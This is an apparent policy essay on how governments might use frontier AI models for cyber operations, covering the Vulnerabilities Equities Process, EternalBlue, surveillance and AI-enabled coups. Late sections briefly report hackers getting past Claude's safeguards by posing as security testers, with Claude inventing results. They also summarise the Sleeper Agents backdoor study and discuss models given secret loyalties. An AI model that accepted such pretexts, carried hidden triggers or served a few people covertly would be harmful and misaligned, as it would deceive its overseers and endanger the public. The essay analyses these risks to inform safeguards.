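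Until those defences exist, biosecurity has to rely more than cybersecurity does on denying attackers access. An infection can spread far beyond its first victims before a vaccine is ready, and the deaths it causes are irreversible, unlike the loss of data that has been backed up. Denying access also hinders defenders less than it does in cybersecurity, because most people who need dangerous biological detail work for universities, companies or public laboratories that a developer can verify, whereas almost anyone who maintains software may need to look for flaws. Even so, every week that a legitimate laboratory waits for approval delays medical research, and vetting may shut out small laboratories in poor countries, where an outbreak could begin.

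Governments can also deny attackers physical materials. An attacker with a software exploit needs only a computer, but a biological attacker also needs materials, and the companies that sell them can check their customers. These checks remain useful after an open-weight model catches up with the frontier. In cybersecurity, further restrictions on a closed model after that point mostly hold back defenders. In biology, a vaccine may still be years away by then, so governments have a stronger reason to test a model before anyone publishes its weights and to require every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

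## Would governments use their lead for defence?

Privileged access to a frontier model protects the public only if officials use it to repair the flaws they find or to prepare for attacks. They may prefer to use it against others, such as a foreign ministry or a critic at home. American agencies report some software flaws to the companies that can fix them and keep others for spying, and outsiders can't check what share they report.

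### Keep a flaw or report it

Suppose an NSA analyst finds an unknown flaw in Windows. If the agency tells Microsoft, hospitals and ministries can install a patch, but so can the foreign army whose messages the NSA hoped to read. If it keeps the flaw secret, it may learn of a planned attack in time to warn the target, but every American machine with the same software stays vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw. The agency can't patch only friendly machines for long, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

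The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends on how soon someone else finds it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover 5.7% of such a stock within a year. At that rate, they would find about a quarter in five years. The flaws typically stayed useful for about seven years.

Nobody outside government knows how many flaws the NSA keeps. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, estimated the number from interviews, public documents and budgets, long before AI sped up the search for flaws. Fortune (2016) reported his estimate as dozens, far fewer than his audience of hackers had guessed.

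### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several agencies weigh their competing interests, or "equities", in a flaw. The NSA had reviewed the flaws it found since the early 2000s, and a 2010 charter was supposed to involve the other agencies. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, agencies did not follow the charter for the first three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that only the NSA was reviewing flaws during that time, and not in the way the charter required.

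The government revealed the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Intelligence officials denied the report and described the VEP to show that they normally disclosed such flaws. The White House published a revised charter in November 2017, a year after a group called the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA hacking tools (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017).

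A flaw goes through these steps:

1. The agency that finds it sends a description to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat has one working day to notify the other members, which include the CIA and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy.
3. Members have five working days to say how either choice would affect their offensive or defensive work.
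4. If they can't agree, the review board votes.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven working days to tell the software's maker. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year. It also has to reconsider within one working day if officials learn that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw.

The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

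Under the 2017 charter, members consider how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence and whether agencies could get the same information another way. They are supposed to disclose the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping it secret. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that officials can measure the risk well. Even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices and bank machines contain its code.

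Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, though they must report how many they leave out. Sellers ask for non-disclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have.

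#### The published figures

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws it had internally reviewed in products made or used in the United States. The Century Foundation objected that the figure does not show when the NSA disclosed each flaw. The agency could have used a flaw for years before reporting it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the first official yearly count, reports 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. The board had considered ten of them in earlier years and kept them secret. The appendix does not give the number still secret. If the other 29 were 90% of the new flaws the board considered, it kept about three, but no outsider can test that assumption. The intelligence agencies also don't record how many of the 39 were patched, although Congress had asked for that number by law.

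Healey called the VEP "a good process for a critical function" in his history of it, *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. He later warned that a president could easily reverse the VEP's preference for disclosure. Congress has written only the reporting duties into law, so an administration can change the rest as long as it notifies the intelligence committees.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was the NSA's exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It could take over a machine without a password or any action by the user. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Some had worried that it was too dangerous to keep, but it brought in a great deal of intelligence.

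- August 2016: the Shadow Brokers start publishing stolen NSA tools.
- Early 2017: the NSA, fearing that the thieves also have EternalBlue, tells Microsoft about the flaw.
- 14 March: Microsoft releases a patch for the versions of Windows it still supports.
- 14 April: the Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue.
- 12 May: WannaCry, a program that spreads by itself with EternalBlue, locks the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demands a ransom. British hospitals cancel thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain later blame North Korea.
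- 27 June: NotPetya enters Ukrainian companies through an update to accounting software, spreads partly with EternalBlue and destroys data around the world.

In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, attributes NotPetya to Russia. He says it was probably the most damaging destructive cyberattack in history and probably caused more than $10 billion in damage.

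The NSA's years of silence about a Windows flaw made both the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks worse. Microsoft supported Windows XP until April 2014, so a warning in 2012 would have produced a routine patch for XP machines too, but their owners got an emergency patch only after WannaCry had begun. Machines bought between 2012 and the attacks would also have come with the fix already installed. The agency also failed to keep the flaw secret, and two hostile states used it in the attacks.

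But WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch was released, and NotPetya 105 days after. If owners had patched half of the remaining machines every 53 days, as British public bodies did before their monitoring service began, 46% would still have been exposed to WannaCry and 25% to NotPetya. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to enter patched ones, so one unpatched computer could bring down an otherwise patched network. Reporting a flaw early gives owners more time to patch, but someone still has to make sure they do it.

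The NSA has since reported some valuable flaws. In January 2020 it publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a weakness in how Windows checks digital certificates. An attacker could have used the weakness to pass off malicious software as genuine.

### Flaws that AI finds

Whether the VEP applies depends on who finds a flaw, not on the tool they use, so a flaw the NSA finds with Mythos should go to the board. The public cannot confirm that this happens. The process doesn't cover flaws that a developer finds itself. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, describes Project Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own equities process. Anthropic decides which maintainers to tell and when, though it has no intelligence operations that would lose access to a target once a flaw was fixed.

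The boundary between public and private discoveries is less clear when a company passes a flaw to the government. The Pentagon helps run Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It is unclear whether military hackers may use a reported flaw before its patch is out. Agencies might also treat a developer's findings as exempt if they received them under a confidentiality agreement. No public evidence shows that they do, but the charter was written with exploit dealers in mind, not companies whose models find thousands of flaws.

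The volume of flaws is also a problem. The government disclosed 39 in a year, while Anthropic reported 530 serious ones to open-source maintainers within weeks of announcing Glasswing. If the NSA worked at that speed, a board that debates each flaw separately could not keep up. In *After the Flood*, former Obama adviser Michael Daniel (2026) argues that the expected surge in discovered flaws demands changes to how the government decides whether to retain them.

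AI also changes how much an agency gains by keeping a flaw secret. In April Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a bug that let shoppers check out without paying and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes this as a common pattern once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool. People who would exploit the bug had probably found it too. Echo's experiment is evidence against such frequent rediscovery, since three models agreed on only one of 121 possible flaws. Rediscovery is probably quick for flaws that AI tools find from an obvious request and slower for those that take a long, expensive search.

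An agency loses less by reporting a flaw if it can find a replacement in a day. Che writes in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* that bugs which Washington, Moscow and Beijing used to hoard are now within reach of "an educated AI user". Reporting a single flaw achieves little when hundreds remain, but an agency with a frontier model could report hundreds at once.

A flaw also stays useful for intelligence for a while after it is reported. According to Che, one week after researchers published the PHP flaws in October, American organisations had patched over a quarter of their exposed services and Chinese ones only 4%. If the NSA had found and reported those flaws, it could still have used them against most Chinese targets that week, while American owners could at least have protected themselves.

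### Offensive use of frontier models

The NSA was reportedly among the first 40 or so organisations to receive Mythos Preview. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency began with its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and by June was exploring offensive operations. It relies on the Financial Times for the last claim. The work on Microsoft's software helps defenders only if the agency reports the flaws it finds. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* mentions networks in China and Iran as possible targets, though it is unclear whether anyone has used the model in a live operation.

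General Joshua Rudd heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. In the spring he set up a joint task force to get commercial AI models onto both organisations' most secret networks (The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*). Cyber Command also received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the command's first AI officer is to bring models into both offensive and defensive operations.

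CISA, the main civilian defender, had lost a third of its workforce by June and faced a proposed budget cut of $500 million, according to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026), a commentary from a company that sells vulnerability research. The cut was only a proposal, but it fits poorly with the claim that the government wants frontier models mainly for defence.

American officials can reply that their rivals are doing the same. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers got past its safeguards by claiming to be security testers. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Google has said that groups linked to China and North Korea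 are pursuing AI to find security flaws. In June a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that attackers were probably already using zero-days developed with AI.

China's rules also favour the state. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) treats unknown flaws as a strategic resource in China's competition with the United States. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to a Chinese ministry within two days of learning of them, usually before they can write a patch.

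In November 2026 intruders broke into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to study news and social media. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) relays reports that early signs point to China, though nobody has officially named a culprit, and that the intruders are believed to have used ARTEX, the tool from the attack on the European Commission. If the reports are right, even a state used a publicly available tool to break into an American intelligence system. The breach did not reach classified networks, but agencies that store frontier models and lists of unpatched flaws are even more attractive targets than the NSA was in 2016.

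Buchanan thinks a state with a model like Mythos would use it for intelligence and for quietly preparing access to foreign networks, because it would find flaws nobody else knew about and would not want to draw attention to them. The lack of confirmed operations is therefore a poor guide to how many there have been. The NSA also does defensive work in public. On 21 October it told organisations that could not immediately repair the PHP flaws to take their websites offline (Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*).

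### Surveillance and pressure on opponents

A government can also use a model to monitor its own citizens. Until recently, it needed people to read letters and listen to calls, which limited how much it could monitor. If a model costs $1 per million tokens and reads 10,000 tokens of each person's messages per day, that is one cent per person per day, or about $1.2 billion a year for 340 million Americans, excluding the cost of collecting the messages. This is roughly 1% of what Congress gave US intelligence programmes in 2024. Money would therefore no longer prevent the government from reading everyone's messages, although doing so would be illegal.

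Vetting buyers does not guarantee that they use a tool as its maker intended. NSO Group, an Israeli company, says it sells its Pegasus spyware only to approved governments, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. Poland, a democracy and a NATO member, bought it in 2017. Its next government told parliament that Polish services had used Pegasus on 578 people by 2022. Many may have been legitimate suspects, but one was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's 2019 election campaign. A developer that gives governments a permissive cyber model relies on the same kind of vetting.

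In the United States, the FBI spied on Martin Luther King and in 1964 sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. Congress responded to such abuses in the 1970s by creating permanent intelligence committees and a court that approves surveillance in national security cases. NSPM-11 also has clauses on civil liberties, but it is a presidential memorandum, so a president can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

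### Seizing power with few helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, police and civil servants. In August 1991, elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did these people's work, a leader might no longer need their consent.

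The paper sets out three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone who helps train a model could give it a secret loyalty, which it might then pass on to the models it helps build. Or a small group could have sole use of systems far better than any human at planning, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons. The third danger grows if AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become very large.

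Secret loyalties are the part of the argument that researchers can most easily test today. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but it is far simpler than plotting on a general's behalf. The argument also assumes that armed forces will hand weapons and command to AI systems, but officers who foresee the danger can refuse.

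The risk depends heavily on how much control a government has. Officials can hardly take over a country with a model they test for 30 days while its developer and other companies have comparable ones. A single national project would come much closer to the sole access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. NSPM-11's ban on letting companies switch off a model protects a military mission from a vendor, but it would equally protect an official who was misusing the model.

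### Whether companies are safer

Leaving frontier models with companies also gives a few people a lot of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include developers' executives, who control a model before anyone else has it, among the people who could attempt a coup. Voters did not choose Sam Altman or Dario Amodei and cannot remove them as they can a president.

Accountability to voters is the best argument for public control, but it depends on voters knowing what the government is doing. They can't punish surveillance they never hear about. A company has no police or army, has to compete for customers and must obey laws enforced by the state, which has no comparable authority above it.

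Governments and AI developers can each restrain the other to some extent. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance formally limited the Pentagon, but the company couldn't see whether officials using Claude Gov complied. Nationalising developers would remove even this weak check on government, while leaving them unregulated would remove the government's check on them.

### Safeguards for each failure

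| What could go wrong | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An agency keeps a dangerous flaw for years | A deadline for reporting it | Owners may still not install the patch |
| Spies overrule the officials responsible for defence | A separate defensive agency with its own models | Fewer people see both sides of the problem |
| Officials use a model against citizens or opponents | Court warrants, and usage logs open to legislators | Logs reveal abuse only afterwards |
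| A model secretly serves a few people | Independent auditors who examine the model and its training | Hidden loyalties are hard to find |
| One office alone controls the strongest model | Access for other branches of government and for allies | More people could leak the model |

The VEP's yearly reviews let an agency keep a vulnerability secret indefinitely. A firmer rule could limit secrecy to 90 days, the time private researchers usually give a software maker, and allow extensions only if a senior official approves them and gives reasons. Two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, proposed closing another gap by forbidding the government to sign non-disclosure agreements when it buys exploits (The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016)). Software makers would also need deadlines for fixing flaws. Michael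 Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, told ChinaTalk that the process is disappointing when a company is slow to fix a problem that officials have warned it about.

Schwartz and Knake also doubted that the NSA could be neutral, since it both gathers intelligence and protects networks. In 2013, a review group appointed by Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive arm a separate agency. The NSA instead merged the two sides in 2016, arguing that attackers and defenders learn from each other. France separates the jobs, with a cybersecurity agency that answers to the prime minister's office and does no spying. CISA could play the same role in the United States, but only if it had enough staff and its own access to frontier models.

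Logs would have to record who used a model, against whom and on what legal authority, and someone outside the agency would have to hold a copy that its staff could not edit. A court could then compare the log with the warrants it had issued. For the VEP, an aide to Senator Ron Wyden wants the public to know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, which would not reveal any particular flaw. The law already required yearly public figures going back to 2018, but the 2023 page was the only one officials had released when Zero Day examined it. Legislators would therefore need a way to enforce any new duty, such as withholding money.

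The auditors in the September accord will examine companies, not the agencies that use their models. To find a secret loyalty, an auditor would need the training data, records of who changed the model, and a way to confirm that the version in use is the one it tested. For a classified model, the auditor would also need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can withdraw.

Congress, the courts and inspectors general could use their own models to search logs too large for people to read. Allied access would help only if the law guaranteed it, because this autumn the White House could cut Britain off from new models without asking anyone. Sharing flaws with allies would also require a change to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), because a flaw that Britain finds and passes on under a memorandum of understanding does not currently have to go before the American board.
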